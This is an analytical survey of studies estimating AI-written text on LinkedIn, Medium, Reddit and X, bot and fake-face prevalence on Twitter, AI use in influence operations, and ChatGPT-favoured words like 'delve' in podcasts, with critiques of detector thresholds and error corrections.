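The web estimates leave out most of social media, where many posts are too short for a detector to judge. Visokay and colleagues note that Open Pangram needs at least 50 words. Anyone who runs a detector on social media therefore has to choose a minimum post length, the threshold score at which a post counts as AI, and whether to count posts, authors or views. These choices can change the result several-fold.

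### Medium, Quora and Reddit up to 2024

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We in the AI-Generated Text World Already?*, collected about 2.4 million texts: 1.17 million Medium articles, 245,000 Quora answers and 982,000 Reddit comments. They dropped texts under 150 characters (roughly 25 words) because their detector was right about 94% of the time on those and over 98% on longer ones. They trained the detector on text from 12 language models, including human posts that a model had polished, so it is meant to flag AI-assisted posts as well as fully AI-generated ones.

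On Medium, the flagged share rose from 1.77% in January 2022 to 37.03% in October 2024. On Quora, it rose from 2.06% to a peak of 38.95% in August 2023, then fell to about 20% by autumn 2024. Sun and colleagues suggest that Quora's own chatbot service, Poe, caused a surge of AI answers and then disappointed users. The detector may also have missed text from newer models, although its figure for Medium kept rising. On Reddit, where the data end in July 2024, the flagged share rose only from 1.31% to 2.45%.

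The figures for early 2022 are nearly all false positives. The detector wrongly flagged 1.82% of known human texts from Medium, 1.36% from Quora and 1.70% from Reddit, about the same as the shares it flagged before ChatGPT. Correcting for these errors barely changes the Medium figure, which falls from 37.03% to about 36.6%, assuming a sensitivity of 98%. The same correction lowers the Reddit figure from 2.45% to 0.8%, or to 1.2% if the January 2022 figure is used as the false positive rate. The AI share of Reddit comments therefore rose from practically nothing to about 1%, rather than merely doubling, and more than half of the comments flagged in July 2024 were probably human.

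The Reddit figure also covers only comments. When Pangram scanned Reddit in 2026, it classed 98.1% of replies as human but 11.6% of the posts that start a discussion as AI. A study of comments alone can therefore find very little AI text even though it is fairly common in posts.

### Long Reddit comments and a threshold of 0.99

La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025), in *Machines in the Crowd?*, started with 38 million comments posted in 51 large Reddit communities from 2022 to 2024, and kept only the 9 million with at least 250 tokens. They scored these with Fast-DetectGPT, which compares the probability a small language model assigns to a text with the probabilities it assigns to altered versions of the same text. They counted a comment as AI only if its score was at least 0.99.

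A threshold that high avoids many false accusations but misses AI comments that score 0.98 or below. As long as the missed AI comments outnumber the wrongly flagged human ones, the estimate is a lower bound on the AI share of long comments. The true share could be far higher, since lowering the threshold to 0.95 doubles the estimate, though an unknown number of the additional flags would be errors.

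The result also doesn't cover the 29 million shorter comments, so the AI-written share of all comments is unknown. If the detector flagged 90,000 comments, that would be 1% of the long ones. The share of all comments would be only 0.24% if no short ones were AI-written, but 1% if people used AI just as often for short comments.

La Cava and colleagues sorted the communities into five types and reported the highest monthly share in each type:

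| Type of community | Highest share among long comments | Where and when |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | 8.46% | r/teenagers, February 2023 |
| Social support | 7.69% | r/malefashionadvice, July 2023 |
| Information seeking | 6.33% | r/askscience, July 2023 |
| Casual chat | 3.13% | r/funny, May 2023 |
| Discussion | 1.28% | r/politics, September 2023 |

These are the highest of many monthly figures, so they overstate typical use. The r/teenagers figure is also doubtful because the detector was already flagging comments there before ChatGPT existed. La Cava and colleagues found that these comments were repetitive and lacked punctuation, and attributed them to earlier text generators. It seems at least as likely that teenagers wrote them, since repetitive text is easy for a language model to predict. The 0.99 threshold may therefore not give a lower bound on AI use in that community.

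Counting by author gives a different picture. At the peak, about 2% of active users had at least one flagged comment, and typically around 20% of those users' comments were flagged. If these users commented as often as everyone else, that would be only 0.4% of comments. La Cava and colleagues conclude that 2% of users produce all the AI text, but a strict threshold makes AI use look more concentrated than it is. If the detector catches 30% of AI comments, it will miss someone who posts one of them 70% of the time, but will catch someone who posts ten of them 97% of the time. Many occasional users of AI are probably among the other 98%. (Some of the heavy users may be bots, which researchers look for in other ways.)

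### LinkedIn: a share of 18% or 63%

In *AI Writing on Social Media Is Associated with Greater Engagement and Productivity*, Wu, Ng and colleagues (2026) scored 995,629 LinkedIn posts of at least 50 words, published between June 2025 and February 2026. They used EditLens, an open model from Pangram and other researchers, which gives each post a probability for each of four classes, from human-written to AI-generated. They combined these probabilities into a score from 0 to 1.

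To validate the score, they also ran EditLens on 109,355 posts from October 2012 to March 2022. The average score was 0.390 for the old posts and 0.504 for the new ones, a difference of 0.91 standard deviations. Within the new sample, an author's higher-scoring posts also contained more of the words and other surface features typical of AI text. This is good evidence that writing on LinkedIn has become more like AI text, but much weaker evidence about any single post, because the two sets of scores overlap heavily.

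EditLens put 23.16% of the new posts in its top class, "AI-generated", but also 6.56% of the old ones. Correcting for that error rate, and assuming that the detector misses nothing, gives a share of about 18%. Counting every post outside the lowest class, "human-written", covers 84.7% of the new posts and 58.1% of the old ones, and the same correction gives about 63%. The two figures measure different things, since the second also includes lightly edited posts. The second also depends much more on whether human writing on LinkedIn stayed the same after 2022. Wu and colleagues sensibly use the continuous score for their analysis and do not present either figure as the AI share of LinkedIn.

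The detector, EditLens, reacts to language, which is a problem when comparing countries. Authors in Brazil had the highest average score, 0.589, against 0.492 in the United States. But only 5.7% of the Brazilian authors' posts were in English, and those averaged 0.483. The high score may reflect how EditLens handles Portuguese more than how much Brazilians use AI.

### Do AI posts get more attention?

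If AI posts attract more readers than other posts, they make up a larger share of what people read than of what people post. Wu and colleagues compared posts by the same author, which removes differences such as how well known the author is. A post with an AI score 0.1 higher than that of the author's other posts received 1.5% more reactions and comments, was 3% longer and was less likely to contain a link. With length, links and eight other features held constant, the association with total engagement was practically zero, though a small association with comments remained.

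Whether to hold length constant depends on why AI posts are longer. If AI lets people write more, and readers respond to longer posts, the extra engagement is an effect of AI. But if people use AI mainly for important announcements, those posts would have been long and popular anyway. The data don't show which explanation is right, and comparisons between authors don't help much either. With controls for length, topic, followers and other features, posts with a score of 1 would get about 23% less engagement than posts with a score of 0.

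Wu and colleagues also followed 44,936 authors over time. Engagement per post rose by 5.6% among authors whose average score rose by at least 0.1, and fell by 6.4% among those whose average score fell by at least 0.1. Wu and colleagues describe the first group as adopting AI, but the two groups are similar in size and their scores changed by almost the same amount in opposite directions: 6,616 authors went from 0.412 to 0.579, and 6,314 went from 0.580 to 0.414. Chance differences between a few posts would produce the same pattern, and the median author in this analysis had only seven posts. The result is therefore weak evidence that starting to use AI increases engagement.

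On Medium, by contrast, Sun and colleagues found that flagged articles received fewer likes than the others, averaging 69 compared with 128. If 37% of articles are AI-assisted and these averages hold, AI-assisted articles receive about 24% of the likes. Age may explain some of the gap, because nearly all articles from before ChatGPT were written by humans and have had longer to collect likes, and Sun and colleagues don't describe matching articles by date.

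### Counting what people see

Browser extensions can measure what people read more directly. 404 Media's *LinkedIn and X Are Flooded With AI Spam, Browsing Data Suggests* reported that as much as 41% of the long posts people see on LinkedIn are probably fully AI-generated. The original study, *AI Content Is Everywhere on Social Media, Especially LinkedIn* (Spero, 2026), is a company blog post by Pangram's chief executive. Pangram's extension scans posts as people scroll and lets them choose whether to share the results. Between the extension's launch on 24 April 2026 and the report on 9 July, users who shared their results contributed 1,002,627 posts of more than 50 words.

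404 Media writes that longer posts are more likely to be AI-generated on every platform, but Spero found this on four of the five, with Substack as the exception. It also writes that LinkedIn posts are far more likely to be AI-generated than the comments under them. Spero found them 1.35 times as likely, and slightly less likely when he compared texts of the same length.

Most importantly, Spero counted each post only once, so a post that a thousand users scrolled past has the same weight as a post that one user saw. His figures are shares of the different posts that reached at least one user, not shares of views. They still reflect exposure more closely than a sample of everything posted would.

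*Scrolling through ghosts* (Cui, 2026) reports similar data from the rival company GPTZero, whose extension has scanned 43 million distinct posts since February. Pangram's figures by length come from a table reproduced in The Decoder's *LinkedIn is the undisputed king of long-form AI slop*.

| Platform | Pangram, 50–250 words | Pangram, over 250 words | GPTZero, July to October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
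| LinkedIn | 30% | 41% | 42% |
| Medium | 28% | 31% | – |
| X | 9% | 29% | 13% |
| Reddit | 3% | 13% | about 5% |
| Substack | 12% | 10% | – |

Pangram and GPTZero rank the platforms that appear in both columns in the same order, so the large gap between LinkedIn and Reddit is unlikely to come from errors peculiar to one detector. The overall averages, 13.8% for Pangram and 18% for GPTZero, mean much less because they depend on which platforms the users visit. LinkedIn supplied a third of the items Pangram scanned and 62% of the items it flagged.

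People who install an AI detector are not typical readers. Spero told 404 Media that his figures are probably a lower bound, because such people are more likely to block or mute accounts that post AI text. That is plausible, but the figures could also be too high if people install a detector because their feeds are already full of AI text. The extensions also miss what people read in phone apps. A Rutgers University study measures AI text in the X and LinkedIn feeds of consenting participants, according to the page for its extension, *Social AI Feed Detector*. This would reduce the bias from studying people who chose to install a detector if participants are recruited without regard to their interest in AI, though those who agree to share their feeds may still be unusual.

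Sampling well-known authors produces yet another figure. PPC Land's *LinkedIn carries 62% of flagged AI content, Pangram data shows* contrasts Pangram's result with one from Originality.ai, which labelled 53.7% of 3,368 long LinkedIn posts "likely AI". Those posts came from only 99 influential profiles, so they are much less informative than posts from 3,368 different people would be.

### The same 100 posts, counted six ways

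Imagine a small platform with 20 authors and 100 posts, and a detector that makes no mistakes:

- Two authors write 20 posts each, all with AI. Each post gets 50 views.
- Three authors write five posts each, one of them with AI. Each post gets 200 views.
- Fifteen authors write three posts each, all without AI. Each post gets 200 views.

Suppose also that 27 of the human posts, but none of the AI posts, have fewer than 50 words.

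| What is counted | With AI | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts | 43 | 100 | 43% |
| Posts of at least 50 words | 43 | 73 | 59% |
| Authors who used AI at least once | 5 | 20 | 25% |
| Authors who used AI for most of their posts | 2 | 20 | 10% |
| Views | 2,600 | 14,000 | 19% |
| Different posts seen by extension users | about 18 | about 68 | 27% |

The last row assumes that extension users account for a random 1% of views and that the extension scans posts of any length. A post with 50 views then has a 39% chance of being seen by at least one extension user, and a post with 200 views has an 87% chance. Counting each scanned post once therefore gives an AI share between AI's share of all posts and its share of all views.

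The order of the rows depends on which authors are popular. If the two heavy AI users got 500 views per post instead of 50, AI's share of posts would still be 43%, but its share of views would rise from 19% to 64%.

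## Bot accounts and influence operations: counting rare and hidden actors

AI-assisted posts are so common on LinkedIn and Medium that an error of one percentage point changes little. Accounts that pose as people to deceive others are much rarer, and their operators try to hide them. Researchers faced this problem long before ChatGPT, when they tried to count bots on Twitter (now X), which are accounts run wholly or partly by software.

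### From 5% to 15% of Twitter

*Online Human-Bot Interactions* (Varol, Ferrara and colleagues, 2017) cites a 2014 filing in which Twitter told the US securities regulator that between 5% and 8.5% of its users were bots. Twitter may have used a looser definition that included real people whose apps contact its servers automatically. In a passage reproduced in MarTech's *Twitter’s Growing Non-Core Users*, the company explained that some apps do this, and that about 14% of active users that quarter had apps capable of it.

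Varol and colleagues estimated the share of bots among about 14 million active English-language Twitter accounts. Their program, now called Botometer, gives each account a score from 0 to 1 based on 1,150 features, such as the timing of tweets and the number of followers. They chose the threshold that best separated bots from humans in labelled examples, and counted the accounts above it as bots. The estimate was 9% when they trained the program on spam accounts that other researchers had caught years earlier with decoys, and up to 15% when they trained it on newer accounts that volunteers had labelled by hand.

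Both estimates are uncorrected shares of accounts that the program flagged as bots. On accounts labelled by volunteers, it wrongly flagged 15% of the humans and missed 11% of the bots. If those rates held for all 14 million accounts, the program would flag 15% of them even if none were bots, and the Rogan–Gladen correction would reduce the upper estimate to zero and make the lower one negative. The rates probably don't hold, because the volunteers' sample contained as many accounts from the middle of the scale, where accounts are hard to classify, as from the two ends. But Varol and colleagues had no better rates to use for a correction.

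Later studies reported similar figures. Ferrara (2022), in *Twitter Spam and False Accounts Prevalence, Detection and Characterization*, lists several, with estimates ranging from about 9% to 21% of accounts, and treats their agreement as a sign that they are reliable. This agreement is weak evidence because some of the studies used versions of the same program, so they could share its mistakes, and several covered only people discussing a particular election, who are not a representative sample of Twitter users.

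### A threshold that decides the answer

Gallwitz and Kreil (2022), in *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*, object to the design of studies that use Botometer to count bots. In these studies, researchers collect accounts that tweeted about a topic, run Botometer on them, choose a score threshold and report the fraction of accounts above it. Lowering the threshold increases the number of accounts counted as bots, so the choice of threshold can reproduce what the researchers expected.

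Keeping the default threshold doesn't solve this, because Botometer's scores already depend on an assumed share of bots. The main score is based on the assumption that roughly half of all accounts are bots. A more cautious score uses 15%, which Varol and colleagues estimated with an earlier version of the program. Researchers who use these scores to estimate the share of bots therefore start from an assumption about that share.

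Known error rates would remove this circularity. If 5% of accounts are bots, a low threshold that catches 95% of bots and wrongly flags 20% of humans gives a raw flagged share of 23.75%. A high threshold that catches 60% of bots and wrongly flags 2% of humans gives 4.9%. The Rogan–Gladen correction returns 5% in both cases. So Gallwitz and Kreil go too far when they see little hope that such tools could be of any value for estimating prevalence. Their objection holds against studies that count flags without correcting for error rates.

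Gallwitz and Kreil also checked whether the flagged accounts were bots. An earlier study had classified 9.9% of the followers of German political parties as bots during the 2017 election campaign. When Gallwitz and Kreil repeated the analysis in 2019 with the same threshold, they got 51.8%. They picked 109 of the 270,572 flagged accounts at regular intervals from the list, examined each by hand, and found no bots. More than a fifth of the 109 had tweeted only once.

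Their second sample came from a study of tweets about vaccines, which had flagged 197,971 of 5.1 million accounts. Of the 121 accounts they could inspect, 116 showed no automation, and many belonged to doctors, researchers and health organisations. The other five were harmless automated accounts, such as a feed of job openings. None of the 230 accounts in the two samples was a social bot in the usual sense of a program that poses as a person to manipulate opinion.

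This shows that nearly all the flags were wrong, but some social bots could have been missed. With none in 121 flagged accounts, up to about 2.4% of the flagged accounts could still be social bots. That is some 4,800 accounts, or 0.09% of the 5.1 million. Another 11 accounts in the sample had been deleted before anyone could look at them. If all 11 were bots, the share of the 5.1 million would be about 0.3%.

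### The bot researchers' reply

In *Demystifying Misconceptions in Social Bots Research*, Cresci, Yang and colleagues (2023) defend the field. Two of them, Kai-Cheng Yang and Filippo Menczer, helped build Botometer. The group defines a bot as any account that is at least partly automated, whatever its purpose, and objects that Gallwitz and Kreil judged Botometer by a narrower definition. The group also points out that the German replication used different accounts and a different detection model from the original study and covered only 0.04% of the flagged accounts, and argues that one detector's failures cannot discredit a whole field.

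The point about definitions is fair, but it makes little difference. Even if all five automated accounts count as bots, the program correctly identified 4% of the flagged accounts in the vaccine study. The complaint that the sample covered only 0.04% of the collection is mistaken, because a sample's precision depends on its size and hardly at all on the fraction it covers. If a tenth of the flagged accounts had been bots, the chance of finding none in a representative sample of 109 would be about one in 100,000.

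Their strongest argument is that the true number of bots is unknown and perhaps impossible to know. Bots operate in networks that behave differently from one another. Researchers do not know the full size of the networks they have found, and know nothing about those they have missed. A program trained on known networks may be excellent at finding similar bots but useless for finding others. This uncertainty is a good reason not to dismiss the threat, but it is an equally good reason to doubt an estimate of 15%.

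The two sides disagree less about practice than their tone suggests. Both want researchers to check flagged accounts by hand. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020), in *The False Positive Problem of Automatic Bot Detection in Social Science Research*, tested Botometer on 4,134 accounts and warned that most studies would unknowingly count many humans as bots. Yang also advises against treating every account above an arbitrary score as a bot. When Elon Musk's team used Botometer to argue that 33% of Twitter's visible accounts were false or spam, Yang told the BBC that the figure "doesn't mean anything", according to Techdirt's *Creator Of Botometer Goes On Media Tour*.

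Gallwitz and Kreil also want people to ignore claims about bots that come without a list of account names. Such a list lets others find errors, but publishing the one from the vaccine study would have labeled about 190,000 people as bots, by Gallwitz and Kreil's own estimate. The study's team took a better approach and gave its list to critics who asked for it.

### One account in two thousand

Suppose 0.05% of accounts are fake, and a detector catches 90% of fake accounts and wrongly flags 0.1% of real ones. These rates are far better than those measured for Botometer. Among a million accounts, 500 are fake and the detector flags 450 of them. It also flags about 1,000 of the 999,500 real accounts, so more than two thirds of its flags are wrong.

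| True share of fake accounts | Fake accounts flagged | Real accounts flagged | Flags that are wrong | Raw flagged share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45,000 | 950 | 2% | 4.6% |
| 0.5% | 4,500 | 995 | 18% | 0.55% |
| 0.05% | 450 | 1,000 | 69% | 0.14% |
| 0.005% | 45 | 1,000 | 96% | 0.10% |

(Counts are per million accounts.)

The true share differs by a factor of ten between the last two rows, but the raw flagged share barely changes. When the true share is this small, even a tiny error in the assumed false positive rate makes the corrected estimate unreliable. If the detector really flags 0.12% of real accounts and the analyst assumes 0.1%, a true share of 0.05% is estimated as 0.07%.

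To measure a false positive rate of 0.1% to within a tenth of its value, a researcher needs nearly 400,000 accounts known to be genuine.

For rare things, it is usually easier to inspect what the detector flagged. If *r* is the raw flagged share, *c* the fraction of flags that people confirm by hand, and *S* the sensitivity, then

share = *r* × *c* / *S*.

For the detector above this is 0.145% × 0.31 / 0.9, or 0.05%. The formula no longer includes the false positive rate, but the estimate still depends on the sensitivity and on whether a person can tell a fake account from a real one.

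### Counting AI-made faces

Two studies of Twitter profile pictures worked this way, looking for faces made by generative adversarial networks (GANs), an older kind of image generator. People who create fake accounts like these faces because a reverse image search doesn't lead back to a real person. The best-known generators place the eyes at almost the same spot in every image.

Yang, Singh and Menczer (2024), in *Characteristics and prevalence of fake social media profiles with AI-generated faces*, took a random sample of 254,275 accounts that tweeted on 1 June 2023 and measured how far the eyes in each profile picture were from their usual position in GAN-made faces. This filter caught 99.4% of the known GAN faces in their collection of fake accounts. It flagged 1,181 accounts in the random sample, or 0.46%. Two of the researchers checked every flagged picture and agreed that 54 were very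 likely GAN-made and 113 were at least likely to be, or 0.021% to 0.044% of the sample. At least nine in ten of the flags were therefore wrong, and reporting the raw share would have made the problem look ten to twenty times as big.

For *AI-Generated Faces in the Real World* (2024), Ricker, Assenmacher and colleagues collected 14,989,385 profile pictures over nine days in March 2023 from accounts in Twitter's live sample of 1% of all tweets. They trained a classifier on 10,000 faces from the website This Person Does Not Exist, which they first uploaded to Twitter and downloaded again to give them the same compression as real profile pictures. The classifier labelled 7,723 of the collected pictures (0.052%) as AI-generated.

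To estimate the classifier's errors, they took a random tenth of the pictures and hand-labelled the 1,000 with the highest scores. They judged 725 fake and 185 real, and were unsure about 90. From the clear cases, they calculated that 1.4% of the classifier's flags were wrong and that it missed about 3% of the fakes. That implies about seven wrong flags per million real pictures. The rate was this low because they were looking for the output of one particular generator, and a general bot detector could not approach it.

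The hand labels also give a rough check on the total. The share would be 0.048% if all 90 unsure pictures were real and 0.054% if all were fake. This range assumes that few fakes scored too low to be among the 1,000. The agreement with the smaller study is also reassuring, but the two studies are not fully independent, because Ricker and colleagues tested their classifier on the 1,420 fake accounts that Yang and colleagues had collected.

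The 0.052% is a share of accounts that tweeted and had set a profile picture, and it leaves out faces from newer image generators, stolen photographs and fake accounts with a cartoon or a landscape. The sampling may also favour real accounts. The median account with an AI face tweeted 0.95 times a day, compared with 3.68 times for other accounts. At those rates, an account with an AI face would have about an 8% chance of appearing in a nine-day sample of 1% of tweets, and another account about 28%. The share of AI faces among all accounts active in those days may well have been higher.

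The accounts with AI-made faces looked suspicious as a group, although such a face doesn't prove bad intent. Nine months later, Twitter had suspended 52% of them, against 5% of a comparison group.

### Signals that only groups give

The clearest evidence in Ricker and colleagues' data comes from comparing accounts with one another. They found 1,579 accounts that posted strings of unconnected English words, each followed by the same Chinese hashtag. All but three of these accounts were created in the same five days in February 2023. About 95% had exactly 106 followers, and about 95% followed exactly two accounts.

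Having 106 followers is unremarkable. If one ordinary account in 500 had that number, about three in a group of 1,579 would have it by chance, but about 1,500 did. No single account in the network provides evidence this strong. As Yang, Varol and colleagues (2023) explain in *Social Bots*, coordinated accounts often look normal individually, so researchers define a measure of similarity between accounts and search for clusters. Gallwitz and Kreil's check is limited for the same reason, since someone who examines 121 scattered accounts could miss a network whose members each look human.

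Accounts can also behave similarly for innocent reasons. Fans of a band repost the same announcement within minutes, and party volunteers share the same slogans. Gallwitz and Kreil note that some accounts in Botometer's training data were labelled bots because they had joined "follow trains", in which human activists follow one another to gain followers quickly. A group detector therefore needs its own false positive rate, measured on genuine communities reacting to similar events. Detecting coordination also doesn't establish automation or AI use, because people can be paid to coordinate their posts.

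Networks also make the shares unstable. The 1,579 accounts were a fifth of all the accounts with AI faces, and without them the share would have been 0.041% instead of 0.052%. That difference came from one operator's work over five days, and it is larger than the uncertainty from the hand labels.

### Operations that someone caught

Most of what is known about AI in influence operations comes from individual investigations. OpenAI bans accounts that use ChatGPT for covert campaigns and publishes some of the cases. Its report *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts that probably originated in China. One group wrote posts blaming data centres for higher electricity prices, and the other produced comments and cartoons against US tariffs and technology policy.

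The second case shows that a provider may see little of an operation. OpenAI linked these accounts to others on X that falsely claimed ChatGPT had leaked their data. None of the others appeared to have posted text from OpenAI's models, so a count of only that text would have missed them. OpenAI connected the accounts because they reposted the same material, quoted the same unrelated post within a few hours of one another, and were all created in late 2025.

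OpenAI has a stake in this subject, since one campaign attacked the company and the other attacked the data centres it depends on. But its report acknowledges that the operators were exploiting concerns Americans already had. A foreign campaign about electricity prices is not evidence that other people who complain about them are fake.

Estimates of AI use in influence operations can depend on whether one counts operations or texts. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes the International Burke Institute, a supposed community of experts with a website full of research. The operators used ChatGPT mainly for social media posts that promoted the site. The site's articles did not come from OpenAI's models, and 34 of the 36 that OpenAI's investigators sampled were copies of work published elsewhere. The campaign would count as an operation that used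 AI, even though a tally of its articles might find almost none written with AI.

The best-known tally comes from the European External Action Service, the EU's diplomatic service, which reports that 27% of the operations it recorded used AI. The unit of counting is the operation, so the figure does not distinguish a campaign with one generated picture from a campaign written entirely by a model. It also covers only operations that somebody found. If a fraction π of all operations use AI, and investigators find a fraction *d*₁ of those and *d*₀ of the others, the share among recorded cases is

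π*d*₁ / (π*d*₁ + (1 − π)*d*₀).

If half of 1,000 operations used AI, and AI made them harder to spot, investigators might find 54 of the 500 with AI and 146 of the 500 without, and report that 27% used AI. If only 100 of the 1,000 used AI, but careless use made them easier to spot, investigators might find 60 of those and 162 of the other 900, and again report 27%. The recorded share can also rise from year to year because investigators have started looking for AI.

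Some cases came to light because the operators were careless. Researchers at the security company Recorded Future found instructions to a language model left in some articles from CopyCop, a network of pro-Russian websites that imitate local news outlets. Such leftovers prove that the operators used a model, but counting them gives only a lower limit on how many articles it wrote, because a careful editor deletes them.

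*Generative propaganda* (Wack et al., 2025, *PNAS Nexus*) compared articles on DCWeekly, a site with ties to Russia, from before and after it began using a language model. After the change, the site published more and covered a wider range of subjects, and its articles were still persuasive in a survey experiment. This comparison is better evidence about the effect of AI than any estimate of the share of operations that use it, though other things at the site may have changed at the same time. It doesn't show how many other sites also began using language models.

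### What a population estimate would need

An estimate for a whole platform would have to start from a large random sample of accounts or posts. Even if researchers could identify fake accounts perfectly, they would need to sample nearly 770,000 accounts to measure a share of 0.05% to within a tenth of its value, and more if the fakes belong to a few networks. Both studies of profile pictures drew on Twitter's free live sample, which the company withdrew in 2023. EU law now obliges large platforms to give researchers access to data, but Yang, Varol and colleagues doubted whether researchers would get the data they need.

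The second requirement is a clean baseline. To measure how often a detector mistakes genuine users for manipulators, researchers need accounts whose owners they can verify, including unusual ones. Posts from before ChatGPT are not a clean baseline here, because paid propagandists were posting long before 2022. Botometer flagged 47% of the members of the US Congress on Twitter as bots in April 2018 and 0.4% a year later. Gallwitz and Kreil suspect that its developers had added these accounts to the training data in the meantime. If so, the second figure is little evidence of how often Botometer misclassifies other users.

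The hardest thing to measure is how many fake accounts the method misses. Checking accounts it did not flag hardly helps. If researchers examined 1,000 of them and found no fakes, the share of fakes among all unflagged accounts could still be 0.3%, six times the 0.05% they were looking for. So they test sensitivity on known fakes, as both studies of profile pictures did. But known fakes are the ones somebody caught, so the test leaves out the most careful operators. Operators also change their tools and habits once a method becomes known, so a sensitivity measured one year may be far too high the next. For both reasons, these results are best read as lower bounds, as Yang, Singh and Menczer present theirs.

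### More AI text, more activity and more influence

A sudden rise in the share of AI-written posts is a poor warning of influence operations, because ordinary users have also adopted AI, and on a scale that hides what the operations do. Suppose influence operations write 0.05% of a platform's posts, all with AI, while the AI share among everyone else's posts rises from 5% to 15%. The platform's overall AI share roughly triples although the operations have done nothing new. Their part of all AI-written posts falls from 1% to 0.3%, so AI text becomes an even poorer clue to manipulation. A rise confined to new accounts that post on one subject at the same hours would be more informative, mostly because of the grouping.

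A busy account doesn't necessarily influence anyone. Of the accounts with AI-made faces, 503 averaged more than 50 tweets a day, but the median account had only 60 followers and 14% had none. OpenAI rates the operations it uncovers on the Breakout Scale, which runs from activity on a single platform with no wider audience to much more serious cases. It put the Chinese operations in the lowest category because most of their posts got little or no response. It rated the Russian campaign somewhat higher because it used several platforms and its Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. Follower counts are also weak evidence of influence, since nobody outside Telegram knows how many of those followers are real or what they thought of the posts.

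Evidence of bot activity around a poll does not show that bots changed its result. *BotPercent* (2023) estimates that 8% to 14% of the users who liked, shared or commented on two of Musk's Twitter polls were bots, and suggests that bots could have changed the results. The votes are not public, so nobody knows whether those accounts voted. In the poll on whether Musk should step down as chief executive, 57.5% voted for the winning side. Even if bots had cast 14% of all votes, all for the winning side, that side would still have led among humans, by 43.5% to 42.5% of all votes. The poll on reinstating Donald Trump was closer, at 51.8% to 48.2%, so bots casting 4% of the votes could have decided the result if nearly all of them had voted the same way.

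## Podcasts and government documents: measuring the influence and adoption of AI models

Speech offers more direct evidence of AI's influence on people than counts of posts do, because people can paste a chatbot's words into a post without absorbing them but can't do that in conversation. If people begin to use more of the words that ChatGPT favours in unscripted speech, they have probably absorbed some of them. *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) examines podcasts for such a change, and its revised version covers episodes up to April 2026.

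### Scoring the words

To find out which words ChatGPT favours, the team had three OpenAI models polish, improve or clarify thousands of human-written scientific abstracts. For each word they compared *p*_H, the fraction of original abstracts that contain it, with *p*_G, the fraction of edited ones that do:

score = ln[*p*_G / (1 − *p*_G)] − ln[*p*_H / (1 − *p*_H)].

A word whose share of abstracts rises from 1% to 20% scores about 3.2. "Delve" scored above 4, higher than any other word. Nobody knows which models and instructions people used, so the team computed each score for 1,000 random mixtures of them and took the median.

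They then drew 1,407,131 English-language episodes from a public podcast catalogue. They transcribed the 931,450 that passed a test for dialogue and analysed the 824,634 that also sounded unscripted. For each month, they calculated the fraction of episodes that contained a given word.

### A stand-in for the years without ChatGPT

A word may become more common for many reasons, so a simple comparison of before and after proves little. Yakura and colleagues used a synthetic control, a method economists developed for judging the effect of a policy on one region by comparing it with a blend of others. Here the regions are words. The synthetic version of "delve" in month *t* is

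*w*₁*y*₁(*t*) + *w*₂*y*₂(*t*) + … ,

where *y*ⱼ(*t*) measures how common comparison word *j* was that month. The weights *w*ⱼ are never negative and add up to one. The calculation picks the weights that make the blend follow "delve" as closely as possible before ChatGPT's release, then keeps them fixed. Any later gap between the word and its blend is the estimated effect.

The comparison words must be ones that ChatGPT has not led speakers to use more or less often. If speakers replaced "explore" with "delve", "explore" would become rarer, and using it as a comparison would exaggerate the effect. The team therefore excluded the 20 words closest in meaning and kept only words that ChatGPT neither overuses nor underuses. The resulting blend for "delve" is 24% "arc", 20% "dose", 16% "convey", 12% "trauma", 11% "Mars" and smaller amounts of six others. The blend resembles "delve" only in its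 past frequency, and the method assumes that this resemblance would have continued without ChatGPT.

As a check, the team treated each of 100 comparison words as if ChatGPT had favoured it. After adjusting for how well each blend had fitted before, none of these words departed from its blend as sharply as "delve" did in science and technology podcasts. The p-value is therefore 1/101, or about 0.01, the lowest possible in this test.

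### "Delve" rises and falls

| Podcasts | "Delve" against its blend, months 13–18 after ChatGPT's release | November 2025 to April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | +44% (+22% to +63%) | −15% (−35% to +8%) |
| Education | +32% (−5% to +75%) | −11% (−40% to +31%) |
| Business | +31% (0% to +67%) | −30% (−50% to +3%) |
| Sports | −7% (−40% to +41%) | −38% (−68% to +13%) |
| Sample from all categories | +9% (−15% to +32%) | −35% (−57% to −7%) |

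(95% intervals in brackets.)

An increase of 44% means that if 5% of episodes would otherwise have contained the word, 7.2% did. The evidence for an increase is good in science and technology and borderline in business. In the general sample the increase could easily be zero, so the team's conclusion that the change happened "at a population scale" goes further than these figures support. Use of the word later fell as its reputation spread and newer models produced it less often, much as in scientific papers.

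The result does not depend on "delve" alone. Of the 36 words with the highest scores, 28 became more common relative to their blends, 13 of them clearly, and 8 became less common, 2 of them clearly. When the team repeated the analysis as if ChatGPT had been released in each of 28 earlier months, the average change was almost zero. This makes it less likely that the words typical of ChatGPT were already becoming more common without it.

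The typical effect is modest, though. Yakura and colleagues report that these words peaked at a median of about 50% above their blends. But the words' average change in trend was 0.030 per year on a base-10 logarithmic scale, a rise of only about 11% after 18 months.

### How unscripted is the talk?

A host reading out a script written by ChatGPT would produce the same signal without having absorbed anything. The team used two filters to screen out scripted speech. First, speaker-separation software had to detect at least two people taking turns at least four times in a ten-minute slice. Second, a classifier rated how spontaneous the speech sounded. It was trained on 399 episodes that three people had rated by counting hesitations, repetitions, filler words and slips, and it was right about 90% of the time.

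Both filters examine only the middle of an episode. The analysed recordings average 54 minutes, which suggests that the transcripts cover whole episodes, including introductions. A host might read an AI-written introduction that promises to "delve into" a subject and then chat freely for an hour. That episode would pass both filters, and a single "delve" would be enough for it to count. Some of the rise may therefore come from scripted speech. Counting words only in the part of each episode that the classifier examined would show how much.

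Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025), in *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, used a smaller, hand-picked sample. They listened to an episode of each candidate podcast and kept 17 conversational shows about science and technology. The sample had equal numbers of episodes from before and after 2022 and totaled 22.1 million words. It contained 20 of the 34 words that earlier studies had linked to AI. The weighted average frequency of those 20 words rose by about 23%, while 87 synonyms showed no significant change.

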